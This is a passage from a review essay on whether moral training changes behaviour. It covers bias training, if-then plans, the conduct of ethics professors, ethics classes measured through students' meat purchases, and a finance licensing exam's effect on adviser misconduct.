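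Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012), in *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, tested this with 91 students over 12 weeks. The teaching itself took only one session, after which the students were supposed to practise on their own. They learned how unintended bias works and what harm it does, along with five strategies:

- noticing a stereotyped thought and replacing it
- imagining people who contradict the stereotype
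- looking for details about the individual
- taking the other person's perspective
- seeking more contact with members of the group

The main measure was the Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort faces and words as fast as they can. In one part of the race version, Black faces share a key with unpleasant words, and in another they share a key with pleasant words. Psychologists count a person who is slower when Black faces are paired with pleasant words as having an implicit bias against Black people.

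According to the summary in *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, implicit bias fell among the trained students but not in the control group, and it was still lower eight weeks after the training. The trained students also became more aware that they might show bias unintentionally, and more concerned about racial bias.

Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the prejudice habit*, repeated the experiment with 292 people and measured them every other day for two weeks. Implicit bias fell in both groups, so the training cannot have caused the whole drop. People may get better at the test when they take it repeatedly. The effect on concern was more robust, while the effect on awareness appeared again but declined in the second week. Two weeks may be too short for strategies that need practice, given how long Lally's volunteers usually took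 to form a habit. But the evidence that this programme lowers implicit bias for more than two weeks still comes mainly from the original 91 students.

Two years later, the researchers recruited some of the participants again and showed them an essay that endorsed racial stereotyping. Those who had received the training were more likely to object to the essay on a public online forum. This is the result closest to moral conduct, though it comes from only part of the sample. It is also weak evidence of an automatic response, because a person writing an objection has time to think. The training may have changed what people believed about race and what they were willing to defend, without much changing their first reactions.

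### Test scores and conduct

Many psychologists had hoped that changing people's implicit reactions would change how they treat others. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) examined this across 492 studies with 87,418 participants. It used network meta-analysis, which can compare two procedures never tested against each other, as long as both have been tested against a third condition, such as no treatment.

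Some procedures changed implicit measures, especially those that paired concepts together, gave people a goal, or tired them mentally. The effects were often smaller than 0.30 and may have been inflated by selective publication. Changes in behaviour were generally trivial, and in a mediation test, changes in the implicit measures did not account for them.

This does not rule out that implicit reactions influence conduct. Suppose a procedure lowers implicit bias by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of bias changes behaviour by 0.2 standard deviations. Behaviour would then change by only 0.06 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect. Most of the studies also tested a single short session and looked only for immediate effects. A real influence might therefore have gone unnoticed, but researchers still need positive evidence of it before they treat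 a better test score as a sign of better conduct.

A faster response on a test and a change in conduct are therefore separate outcomes. After training, one manager might sort Black faces with pleasant words more quickly but still interview the same kinds of applicants. Another might get the same score as before but treat applicants more equally because she now follows a checklist. An experimenter who used only the test would count the training as a success with the first manager and a failure with the second. The same caution applies to if-then plans. Many experiments on them measure how fast people press a key, and the plans' average effect on behaviour is at the low end of the range.

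### Why "be fair" makes a poor plan

Unlike a commitment to be fair, the plan "if one of them complains, I will ask the other what happened" specifies something to notice and something to do. A manager could turn that commitment into a plan such as "if I open an application, then I will read the work history before the name", but this would cover only one of the many situations in which she might be unfair.

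Planned responses transfer to some new situations. Bieleke and colleagues describe a study of 139 British drivers who made plans to avoid speeding and then used a driving simulator. Drivers sped less than those who had made no plan if they had planned for the situations they met, such as being stuck behind a slow vehicle, or for similar ones, such as being stuck in stationary traffic. Plans for traffic lights turning red did not help, though the goal of not speeding applied just as much.

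Bieleke also had students sort geometric figures by pressing keys. Some made an if-then plan for one figure, while others only set themselves the goal of sorting it quickly. The other figures either resembled the planned one or did not, and required either the same key or a different one.

| Figure | Goal only | If-then plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planned figure | 721 ms, 97.3% correct | 624 ms, 96.2% correct |
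| Looks similar, same key | 728 ms, 95.2% | 656 ms, 95.5% |
| Looks similar, different key | 826 ms, 94.3% | 796 ms, 90.5% |
| Looks different, same key | 845 ms, 90.5% | 816 ms, 83.7% |
| Looks different, different key | 816 ms, 93.2% | 772 ms, 92.3% |

The plan made students respond faster to the planned figure and to similar ones that needed the same key. But they made more mistakes when a similar figure needed a different key, or when a figure looked different but needed the planned response. If this carries over to moral conduct, the manager's plan for applications could make her slightly less likely to notice that she keeps interrupting the women in a meeting.

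She could make a separate plan for each occasion, but Bieleke and colleagues warn that forming several plans at once may make them less effective. Repetition might help if she adopted the plans one at a time, but at roughly two months each, she could adopt only a handful a year.

Calvin Lai and his colleagues compared specific instructions with general values more directly in a test of 17 ways to reduce implicit racial bias. According to *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*, eight worked. Strategies for overriding bias were among the most effective, while encouraging egalitarian values had no effect. One successful method was an if-then plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face. But Lai's team measured success with an implicit test immediately afterwards, and when they retested nine methods in 2016, the effects disappeared within hours or days. So a specific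 plan can quickly change a fast response, but the change may not last, and Lai's results don't show how participants treated anyone.

Specificity probably explains only part of the difference between the two kinds of training. People who plan to vote or eat fruit usually have no competing reaction as old as a racial stereotype, and they can tell whether they have followed through. Unfairness is harder to notice, especially one's own. Training against prejudice could therefore fail where a plan to eat fruit succeeds, even if both named equally clear cues.

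Bieleke and colleagues instead suggest making the response more general by planning to think reflectively. The manager might resolve, "If I am about to reject an applicant, then I will reread the application and look for reasons to invite them." This plan has a clear cue and would apply to every applicant she is about to turn down. If it became automatic, she would deliberate out of habit.

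## The conduct of ethics professors

Ethics professors should be good evidence on whether more thought leads people to act better, as a manager expects when she makes herself reread an application before rejecting it. They spend decades reasoning explicitly about fairness, honesty and what people owe to strangers. If that practice leads to good conduct, their behavior should show it.

Since 2007, the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have compared the conduct of ethicists with that of other philosophers and of professors outside philosophy, and have found almost no difference.

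### Votes, emails and library books

People tend to describe their own conduct favorably, so Schwitzgebel and Rust used records and direct observation where they could. They matched professors' names to voting records. They sent professors up to three emails that seemed to come from undergraduates, with questions about office hours, for example. At philosophy conferences, they counted slammed doors, audible chatting and litter in ethics sessions and other sessions. Schwitzgebel also searched the catalogues of 32 academic libraries for missing philosophy books, choosing obscure titles that mostly specialists would borrow.

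To study conduct that is harder to observe, Schwitzgebel and Rust surveyed professors in five US states in 2009. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2011) reports that 573 of 980 replied. The researchers promised half of the professors they contacted a $10 donation to charity if they answered, which provided one direct measure of generosity.

| Measure | Source | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
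|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes per year | State records | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Replies to student emails | Test emails | 62% | 59% | 58% |
| Paid the conference fee | Payment lists | 74% | 76% | |
| Left trash in the room | Observation | 12% | 12% | |
| Borrowed books missing or over a year late | Library catalogues | 8.5% | 5.7% | |
| Answered the survey with / without the donation | Response rates | 59% / 59% | 67% / 59% | 55% / 52% |
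| Gave at least 3% of income to charity | Self-report | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Registered as an organ donor | Self-report | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| No contact with mother for over 30 days | Self-report | 10% | 11% | 8% |

(The rows on fees and trash compare people at ethics sessions with people at other sessions, and the row on books compares ethics books with other philosophy books.)

*The Behavior of Ethicists* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) reviews all 18 of the pair's measures and counts one on which ethicists did worse, the missing books. The two charity measures point in opposite directions, and the other 15 show no significant difference. In a pooled analysis that weights 17 of the measures equally, ethicists broke the relevant norm 30.1% of the time and other philosophers 31.0%.

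Colleagues' opinions were nearly as even. At a conference in 2007, Schwitzgebel and Rust offered passing philosophers chocolate to rate the conduct of one ethicist and one specialist in metaphysics or epistemology from their own department. They rated the ethicist higher in 44% of cases and lower in 30%, but this difference came mainly from raters who worked on ethics themselves, according to *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason* (Rust and Schwitzgebel, 2013).

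The self-reports may be unreliable. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and who received all three test messages, only 31% answered all three. Some later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised. But ethicists' self-reports were about as accurate as those of the other professors, so the inaccuracies probably don't hide a difference between the groups.

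The blog post *ethicists should look less ethical* objects that such measures take ordinary morality for granted. Ethicists who discovered that an ordinary rule was mistaken would be right to break it, but would score worse for doing so. This could matter for some rules, but the ethicists surveyed mostly accepted the ones Schwitzgebel and Rust tested. For example, 90% rated voting regularly as good, and 83% rated failing to answer student emails consistently as bad.

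### Condemning meat and eating it

In the survey, professors rated "regularly eating the meat of mammals" on a scale from very bad to very good, and later reported whether they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated eating meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate meat at the last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |

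The groups differed greatly in their opinions about eating meat but only slightly in whether they had eaten it at their last dinner. Ethicists reported fewer meat meals per week than the other two groups (4.1, against 4.6 and 5.3), and more of them reported eating none. But some respondents seem to have understated their weekly figures, which are easier to fudge than an answer about a single recent dinner. Of those who claimed one meat meal a week, 21% said they had eaten it the evening before, although the expected share was at most 14%.

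The same survey suggests that ethicists do not ignore their own opinions about eating meat. Among ethicists who rated it as bad, 27% had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52% of those who did not rate it as bad. For professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23% and 51%. Professors who condemned eating meat were therefore roughly 25 to 28 percentage points less likely to have eaten it at that meal. The share who condemned it was 41 points higher among ethicists than among the other professors, so one would expect the share who had eaten it to be about ten or eleven points lower. The actual gap was eight points, and the sample was too small to distinguish that from zero.

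The comparison with other professors is therefore consistent with moral opinions having a moderate effect on what people eat. It is also consistent with the reverse, in which people who like meat too much to give it up decide that eating it is acceptable. Neither explanation on its own fits the comparison with other philosophers, who condemned eating meat less often than ethicists did but ate slightly less of it.

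Until 2019, all of this evidence came from one research group. Schoenegger and Wagner (2019), in *The moral behavior of ethics professors*, then surveyed 417 professors in German-speaking countries and also found that ethicists behaved no better than other academics on the vast majority of issues. Unlike in the earlier results, the ethicists were not consistently stricter in their opinions, and on some issues they were more lenient. The results also differed on meat, where ethicists both held stricter views and reported eating less of it. This is the best sign so far that ethicists' reasoning affects what they do, though it rests on self-report, and people who already avoided meat may have been more inclined to take up ethics. Schoenegger and Wagner also found that the professors they surveyed differed from the American professors over meat far more than ethicists differed from their own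 colleagues.

### Whether philosophers judge more steadily

Studying ethics might have improved ethicists' moral judgment without improving their behavior. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested this with pairs of moral dilemmas, including the switch and footbridge cases. People who read the footbridge case first tend to judge the switch case more harshly, presumably to keep their answers consistent. The order of the cases should not affect an expert's verdict.

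In a 2012 study, the order in which philosophers saw moral dilemmas shifted their verdicts as much as it shifted other academics'. Some philosophers also seemed to reason post hoc, adjusting their principles to fit their verdicts despite years of training in argument. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to an end than as a side effect, which would justify treating the switch and footbridge cases differently. Of the philosophers who saw the switch case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the footbridge case first.

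The larger follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), did not replicate the effect on the doctrine, so that effect remains doubtful. The effect on verdicts was robust. The study included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other fields. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases as equally good or bad when the switch case came first, and 56% did when it came second, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. The larger shift among ethicists could be due to chance, but they were no steadier than the other philosophers.

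Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked half of the participants to reflect, making them wait 15 seconds before answering and telling them to imagine other versions of the case. These participants took about twice as long as the others, yet the order of the cases affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion about the trolley problem were no less affected by the order.

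The wording of a choice had an even larger effect. Participants chose between a programme that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the gamble when the options described how many people would be saved, and 79% preferred it when the same options described how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

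Years of arguing about trolley problems do not seem to give philosophers settled intuitions about them. One reason may be that, unlike people who learn the bat-and-ball problem, philosophers have no way to check their answers. Without such feedback, practice may make a person quicker and more fluent at defending her verdicts but no more consistent in reaching them.

### Why ethicists might behave like everyone else

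Haidt has cited the studies of ethicists to support his view that people mostly reason to justify what they already feel. But if moral reasoning had no effect at all, it should not change opinions either, and the American ethicists held stricter views than professors outside philosophy about eating meat, giving to charity, and donating organs and blood. They can hardly have adopted those views to excuse their own behavior, since believing that eating meat is wrong makes it harder to justify.

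The results on voting fit Haidt better. All three groups voted equally often, but the correlation between how often people voted and how highly they rated voting was .36 for ethicists, .14 for other philosophers and .01 for other professors. Ethicists may have adjusted their views on voting to fit their habits. For charity the order was reversed, with ethicists' opinions matching their reported giving least well, and across all the issues ethicists' conduct matched their opinions about as closely as the other groups' did. A weaker claim could still be true, that reasoning changes what ethicists believe but not what they do.

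Schwitzgebel (2018) suggests in *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity* that this might happen because most people try to be about as good as their peers, whatever they think morality requires. His example is a professor who defends vegetarianism in class and then eats a cheeseburger in the cafeteria, where nearly everyone else is eating meat. The argument has lowered the professor's opinion of everyone, but he still eats meat. Someone like this would never get the practice that could make the rule automatic, because he never starts to follow it.

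Some evidence suggests that people base their conduct on what others do. In Arizona's Petrified Forest, 8% of visitors stole wood on paths where a sign said that many past visitors had taken some, compared with 1.7% where a sign asked them not to. But 92% of visitors on the first paths took nothing, and Schwitzgebel admits that they may have been following a fixed rule. The German-speaking ethicists are also hard to explain this way, because they reported eating less meat than their colleagues. Perhaps they compare themselves with other ethicists. Schwitzgebel adds that a person who gives up meat may feel entitled to neglect her emails, but with that addition the hypothesis could fit almost any result.

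Ethicists may instead reason about the wrong things. Writing about runaway trolleys doesn't give someone practice in treating students well, and people in laboratory studies mostly improved at the specific things they had practised. Rust and Schwitzgebel point out that ethicists should then behave better only on the topics they study. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions did leave less trash than others (3% against 12%), but that 3% is two people out of 67, and tidy people may be drawn to the subject. Ethicists write a great deal about eating meat and giving to charity, so the effect should be clearest there, yet the American results on both were equivocal. Applied ethicists, who work on practical questions, did not behave detectably better than those who study the nature of morality in general, but with only about 100 people in each group, the survey could have missed a modest difference.

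In *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* (2015), Schwitzgebel argues that reflection does change how people behave, but for the worse as often as for the better. It might lead a professor to vote in a minor election one week and give them a clever argument for keeping a library book the next. The missing ethics books fit this quite well. But if reasoning improved some ethicists and corrupted others, their conduct should vary more than their colleagues' does, and on a seven-point summary of the survey all three groups had the same standard deviation, 1.2. The good and bad effects would have to cancel within each person, and do so almost exactly for voting, emails, litter and the other behaviours, which seems an unlikely coincidence.

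Ethicists may also have started out worse. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine people with weak moral feelings who take up ethics because they have to work out what others sense, and whose reasoning then brings them up to average. Such people should do worse at everyday courtesy, where feeling is a good guide, and better on questions such as charity, where it may not be. But the ethicists' courtesy was ordinary. Nobody has measured ethicists' moral feelings before they took up the subject, so there is little direct evidence for or against this explanation.

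### What a comparison of professions leaves open

Suppose that ethicists and chemists each answer 60% of their students' emails. Reasoning about ethics may have made no difference, or the ethicists might have answered only 50% without it. It may also have led them to answer some emails and to decide that others didn't need an answer. Or ethicists may think no more about their emails than chemists do, in which case the comparison does not test moral reasoning. A larger sample would make the 60% more precise, but it would not help distinguish between these explanations.

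Nor can the comparison show whether an ethicist who replies to a student does so automatically.

To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how people behaved before they did the reasoning, or to randomly assign who does it. They can't assign people to careers in philosophy, but they can assign students to a single class. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) used dining receipts to compare what students bought before and after such a class.

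## Ethics teaching followed by records of conduct

Before seeing any dining receipts, Schwitzgebel and his co-authors, Peter Singer and Bradford Cokelet, disagreed about whether a class on the ethics of eating meat would change what students bought. Singer, a well-known defender of vegetarianism, and Cokelet had both taught the topic, and they expected students to buy less meat after the class. Schwitzgebel had found that ethicists condemn eating meat more than other professors do but eat about as much of it, and he expected the class not to change students' purchases. All three expected it to change what students said about eating meat.

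Eating meat suits a test like this because students choose meals every day and the cash register records what they choose. Most philosophers who write about the subject also agree that the typical North American should eat less factory-farmed meat, so good arguments ought to push students in one direction. On a more divided question, a class might move some students one way and some the other, and the average would not show it.

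### One reading and one discussion

*Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,332 students in four large introductory courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week in 2017, about half of the discussion groups studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied the ethics of giving to charity. Students in the meat groups read ten pages by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of factory-farmed animals. They discussed the article for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could also watch an 11-minute film with footage from factory farms. The charity groups read Singer's argument that people should give away the money they would spend on luxuries.

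The researchers obtained records of 13,642 purchases that 495 of the students had made on campus with their ID cards. They focused on purchases of $4.99 or more, about the price of a cheeseburger, because most people's snacks and drinks are vegetarian anyway.

Cokelet and Singer were right. Among students who had studied the ethics of eating meat, the share of these larger purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45%, while among those who had studied charity it stayed at 52%. If the teaching had no effect, the two groups' changes would differ this much by chance only about 2% of the time. About a week after the class, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

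Hardly anyone became a vegetarian. The researchers checked the receipts of the students who bought the least meat and found one who had bought meat before the class and only vegetarian food afterwards. Most of the change came from many students who each bought meat a little less often. The change did not fade during the weeks the records covered. The meat group's share was 47% in the first two weeks after the class and 45% over the whole period after it.

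There are some reasons for caution. In the spring, the researchers assigned many of the students almost at random by slowly raising the enrollment limits of paired groups that met at the same time, but they could not do this in the autumn. The teaching assistants also chose their own topics, and everyone who chose to teach about meat was a vegetarian. Students may therefore have been responding to a likeable teacher as much as to an argument.

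A second measure showed no effect. Students received a $10 voucher for a campus restaurant, and 10% of those who used it bought a vegetarian or vegan meal, whichever topic they had studied. But students used only a third of the vouchers, and the result is statistically compatible with a difference of up to six percentage points, nearly as large as the effect in the receipts. The two measures may also differ because some students replaced a burger with chips and a frappuccino rather than a vegetarian meal. Nine in ten voucher purchases contained meat, against about half of the larger card purchases, which included many expensive drinks and snacks.

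### The same class with and without a film

In autumn 2019, Schwitzgebel and colleagues repeated the class with 730 students and mostly non-vegetarian teaching assistants. Half of the discussion groups began with the film, and the rest did not see it.

| Larger purchases that contained meat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, studied meat | 52% | 45% |
| 2017, studied charity | 52% | 52% |
| 2019, studied meat with film | 51% | 37% |
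| 2019, studied meat without film | 50% | 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 52% | 53% |

In the film and non-film groups combined, the share fell from 51% to 42%. It fell by about eight points whether or not the teaching assistant was a vegetarian, so having vegetarian teachers, as in 2017, was probably not essential to the drop.

It is less clear whether the film was necessary. Among students who did not see it, the fall in larger purchases was small enough to be due to chance. The figure for all purchases, including snacks, fell from 30% to 25%, which was only just statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that reading and discussion can change what students buy without a film. That seems likely, because these students changed their opinions just as much as those who saw the film, but their purchase data come from only 57 people.

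The follow-up had no randomly assigned comparison group. Every student in its three courses studied the ethics of eating meat, so the researchers compared the 113 participants who had usable receipts with 226 students from outside the courses. These students had adjacent ID numbers, which meant they had enrolled at the university at about the same time as the participants. The two groups bought similar amounts of meat before November, but the comparison students had not chosen to take philosophy, and something else in the courses could have put the participants off meat. The 2017 experiment is less open to this objection because both of its groups attended the same lectures. Its main weakness was that the teachers were vegetarian, which the follow-up addressed, so the two experiments are more convincing together than either is alone.

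The result is surprising given the conduct of ethics professors. The philosopher Eddy Nahmias suggests that professors made whatever changes they were going to make when they were students. Ethics teaching may also be unusually effective on the topic of meat. In 2017, the students who read Singer's case against luxuries were, if anything, less inclined to give them up than the students who had read about meat.

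### Opinions, plans and reactions to food

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that such a class might lead a student to pass over the burger by changing what the student believes, by prompting specific plans (such as choosing the vegetarian dish at lunch tomorrow), or by changing the student's spontaneous reaction to a food such as ham. A changed reaction would come closest to an automatic response. The receipts cannot show how much thought each choice took, because nobody timed the students at the counter or gave them a second task while they chose. They do give some idea of how much of the change came from new opinions.

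Students' meat purchases after the class seem to have depended less on their opinions about factory-farmed meat than one might expect. In 2017, the correlation between condemning such meat and the share of a student's later purchases that contained meat was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation between students. The correlation was weak partly because the records held about six larger purchases per student after the class, so each student's percentage depended a good deal on luck.

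The follow-up allows a rough estimate of how much of the fall in meat purchases came from changed opinions. The share of students who condemned factory-farmed meat rose by 17 points, from 37% to 54%. After the class, students who condemned it bought meat in 35% of their larger purchases, compared with 50% for students who did not. If condemning meat lowers a student's share by 15 points, a 17-point rise in condemnation should lower the average by about two and a half points. The actual fall was nine points. Changed opinions may explain more of the fall than this estimate suggests, because it leaves out students who already condemned meat and came to feel more strongly about it. They may also explain less, because people who love meat are probably slower to condemn it, so some of the 15-point gap may come from taste.

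Plans may explain some of the rest. At the end of each discussion in 2019, the teaching assistant offered students an anonymous pledge to eat no factory-farmed meat for 24 hours and then left the room. About 39% pledged, and in the later questionnaire a third of all respondents said they had pledged and kept to it. A one-day pledge can't directly explain purchases weeks later, but it may have shown some students that they could manage without meat. In one group, a student announced that they were going to pledge, which seemed to encourage others. The share who pledged ranged from 5% to 79% across groups. Students may also have learned from such moments that people like them sometimes avoid meat, which would change their sense of what is normal more than their view of Rachels's argument.

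Students who saw the film did not condemn meat more often than students who didn't see it, but they seem to have cut their meat purchases more. This fits the idea that the footage changed their reaction to meat, making it less appetizing, without making the argument more persuasive. But with only about 56 students in each group, the difference in purchases may be due to chance.

### Three years of college meals

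Schwitzgebel and colleagues had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the COVID-19 pandemic prevented it. Andrew Jalil, Joshua Tasoff and Arturo Vargas Bustamante have a much longer record. They assigned ten economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles to hear either a 50-minute talk about meat or one on an unrelated topic, then tracked what the students ate in the dining halls.

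Accounts of the first year disagree. According to Schwitzgebel and colleagues, the 2020 paper by Jalil's team shows that meat fell from about 58% to 54% of meals, then slowly returned to its old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* on an earlier version of the paper reports that the effect was strongest in the first semester but remained significant throughout the year. Part of the disagreement may arise because Schwitzgebel and colleagues appear to give simple averages, whereas the main estimates from Jalil's team adjust for which students were eating and the date.

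Later data suggest that the effect probably didn't fade. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) tracks the same students through more than 100,000 meals. The table shows how much the chance of choosing a meal with meat fell in the group that heard the talk, relative to the other group.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
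|---|---|---|---|
| All participants still on campus | 4.6 points | 6.4 points | 9.7 points |
| The 145 who bought meals in all three years | 7.5 points | 7.9 points | 9.7 points |

Much of the apparent doubling of the effect in the first row occurred because final-year students, who seem not to have responded to the talk, graduated and dropped out of the data. Among the students who stayed, the effect was fairly steady. The result is also less certain than the number of meals suggests, because the researchers assigned whole classes, and with only ten of them the two groups did not match perfectly. Before the talk, 59% of meals in one group contained meat, compared with 66% in the other. The analysis removes this initial difference by comparing each student with their own earlier choices, but the classes might still have diverged over three years for reasons other than the talk.

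Three years is a long time for a single talk to matter. Perhaps the students remembered the argument and applied it at each meal. The talk spent about 25 minutes on climate change and stressed that beef causes more emissions than chicken or fish, so a student who applied that argument should have given up beef first. Over the three years, beef fell by 1.9 points from a starting level of about 18% of meals, and poultry and fish by 3.9 points from about 42%. In proportion, that is roughly a tenth of each. In the second year, beef hardly fell at all. The estimates for beef are imprecise, but they suggest that students kept the conclusion, to eat less meat, better than the reasoning behind it. (Another 20 minutes of the talk were about health, so for some students the conclusion may not have been a moral one.)

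The students may also have formed a habit. They received a list of the plant-based meals available in the dining halls, then ate in the same halls several hundred times. Lally's volunteers similarly repeated simple acts in a constant setting, and the acts came to feel automatic after a couple of months. Because the menus rotated, students could not order the same dish every day, but they could get used to looking for the vegetarian one. Tracking what they ate after graduating would help test this explanation. A habit that depended on the dining halls should weaken once they ate elsewhere, whereas a conviction about meat should persist.

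Less intensive efforts have done worse. *Changing Hearts and Plates*, a randomized trial of animal-welfare pamphlets on a college campus, found no significant long-term effect overall on about 200,000 meals across two academic years. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a meta-analysis of 112 attempts to change what people eat, reaches the conclusion in its title. The California classes may have succeeded partly because students had to pay attention for most of an hour.

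*Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities* (Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues, 2025) reports two British experiments in which videos had much larger effects, but on one meal each. In Edinburgh, people received a café voucher after watching a 40-minute video. Among those who used it, 73% of the 22 who had seen a video about farming and the environment chose a meal without meat, compared with 29% of the 17 who had seen one about renewable energy. At Cambridge, about 20% of students who saw a video on the environment or on ethics chose the plant-based option for a formal dinner, compared with none of the control group. Someone choosing a single meal soon after a video can easily still have it in mind, so these results are the most likely of all to reflect a remembered argument.

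### An exam with less ethics in it

A change to an American licensing exam provides evidence about more serious misconduct. Financial representatives who want to sell investment advice can qualify by passing the Series 66. Until the end of 2009, rules and ethics made up 80% of the exam, and technical material, such as the theory of capital markets, the other 20%. From 2010, each made up half. Candidates who passed before the change therefore had more reason to study what advisers owe their clients and what they may not do.

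In *Can ethics be taught?*, Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter (2020) used this change to compare advisers who worked for the same employer in the same place and year. For example, two advisers in one firm's Denver office in 2014 might have passed the exam in 2009 and 2011. They would have the same managers, kind of clients and regulator, so none of these could explain why only one of them forged a signature that year. The 2009 adviser would have had longer to learn the job, so the researchers also accounted for experience. They used records of nearly 1.2 million representatives and advisers between 2007 and 2017.

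Advisers who had passed the older exam were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct in any given year than those who had passed the newer one. The absolute difference is small because misconduct is uncommon. Sutherland (2020), in *Study finds ethics can be taught—in finance, at least*, reports that about 8% of people in these jobs have misconduct on their record, ranging from failing to mention a risk to theft. If 1% of advisers who passed the newer exam committed misconduct in a given year, about 0.75% of those who passed the older one would.

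The two Denver advisers may have differed before they took their exams. An exam with more technical questions might attract candidates who care less about clients, or fail some who care a great deal. Candidates had worked in the industry for five years on average, so many already had a conduct record, good or bad. The exam made the most difference among people with no earlier misconduct. If selection explains the result, the exams must have selected for something these records did not show. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that selection is not the whole explanation.

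Another problem is that the exam gained technical questions as it lost ethics questions. Advisers with more technical training might, for example, sell more complicated products and so attract more complaints. A comparison of the two exams can't separate this from the effect of studying less ethics.

The researchers think the older exam changed advisers' sense of what is acceptable as well as teaching them the rules. Their main evidence is that fraud, theft and deception were also rarer among those who had passed it. Walsh points out in *Can ethics be taught?* that such acts are so obviously wrong that ignorance of the rules can hardly explain them. This argument has some force, but studying the rules can also teach an adviser how regulators catch thieves and what happens to them. Sutherland allows for this when he says, in MIT Sloan's *Can ethics be taught?* (2019), that training can make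 advisers value their reputation more and find misconduct psychologically harder. Weighing a risk to one's reputation is deliberation, but an adviser who feels uneasy at the thought of deceiving a client may not need to deliberate.

Sutherland calls the exam's effect "priming", meaning that early exposure to rules and ethics prepares people to behave well later. Psychologists usually use the word for something much briefer, such as recognizing "slim" faster after seeing "cake". An effect that lasts for years needs another explanation. New advisers may have followed the rules deliberately at first, until practice at work made this routine. The exam had the most effect on the least experienced advisers and little or none on those who had already offended, which would fit if it can help form a first habit but not replace an old one. But people new to a job may instead be less sure of what is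 acceptable in it, and so more willing to accept what an exam teaches.

The exam made less difference in firms where misconduct was common. This is easier to explain if advisers were relying on a sense of what is acceptable, which colleagues can change, than if they were following rules without thinking. Advisers who had passed the older exam were also more likely to leave employers with a scandal, sometimes before it became public. Resigning is a deliberate decision, so the exam affected more than quick reactions.

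### What most studies of ethics courses measure

Few studies of ethics teaching have records like these. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, Schwitzgebel (2013) found only two that set out to measure students' behavior directly, both in the laboratory, while the rest mostly measured what students said.

Two meta-analyses from 2009 summarize much of that research. One combined 25 studies of business ethics teaching and found an average effect of d = 0.29. The other found an average effect of d = 0.42 across 20 studies of ethics teaching in the sciences, including courses on the responsible conduct of research. The outcomes were mainly attitudes and self-reports, so neither figure is comparable to the average effect of if-then plans on behavior, which is slightly below 0.29. As Schwitzgebel and colleagues note, a 2017 meta-analysis of ethics teaching in the sciences still did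 not consider behavior as a measure of success, and almost all the studies in it used tests of moral reasoning, attitudes or knowledge.

One popular measure of moral reasoning is the Defining Issues Test. People read about a dilemma, such as whether to steal an expensive drug to save one's spouse, and rate how much various considerations matter. They score higher if they give more weight to whether the law is getting in the way of someone's most basic claim than to whether the druggist deserves to be robbed. In a 1997 survey, accountants who had taken a college ethics course scored about eight points higher on a 90-point scale than those who had not. Only 16% of the accountants who received the survey answered it, and those who took the course may have been more interested in ethics to begin with. Even if the course did raise their scores, it may only have taught them which reasons sound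 mature.

Other studies in this literature are no stronger. One compared 50 students in an ethics course with a control group of six. Schwitzgebel points out that researchers often test courses they favor, that students like to tell teachers what they want to hear, and that journals prefer positive results. These biases should make ethics courses look more effective than they are, yet the average effects are modest.

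The few studies of behavior in his review found no overall effect. At two universities that invited students to donate to charity when they registered for classes, philosophy students gave more often than others, but they did not become more generous during their studies. In one laboratory study, 230 business students reported how many words they had found in a puzzle, and the highest scores won money. The experimenters later took the puzzle sheets out of the trash and counted the circled words. About 16% of the students had claimed more words than they had circled, and those who had taken a business ethics course were no less likely to have done so.

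The other laboratory study, by Brian Mayhew and Pamela Murphy, comes closest to testing whether students had made a rule their own. Business students reported their scores on a trivia quiz and earned money for correct answers. When the reports were anonymous, students who had taken an ethics course exaggerated as much as an earlier group who had not been offered one. When the reports were not anonymous, those who had taken the course exaggerated less. Mayhew and Murphy suggest that the course taught students what others expected of them, but that the students did not adopt those expectations as their own. The groups came from different years, so the course may not explain the difference. Still, someone who reports honestly without thinking about it should do so whether or not the report is anonymous.

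The investment advisers knew that misconduct could end up on a public record, so the risk of exposure may also have improved their behavior. This is less likely for the students in Riverside, since nobody had told them that researchers would read their lunch receipts.

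## Programmes that train people to pause and reconsider

A student choosing lunch has time to remember an argument about factory farming, but a teenager who is shoved in a school corridor may react within a second. Some programmes prepare people for such moments by training them to notice that they are about to react and to ask whether they have understood the situation, rather than by teaching them a moral rule about violence.

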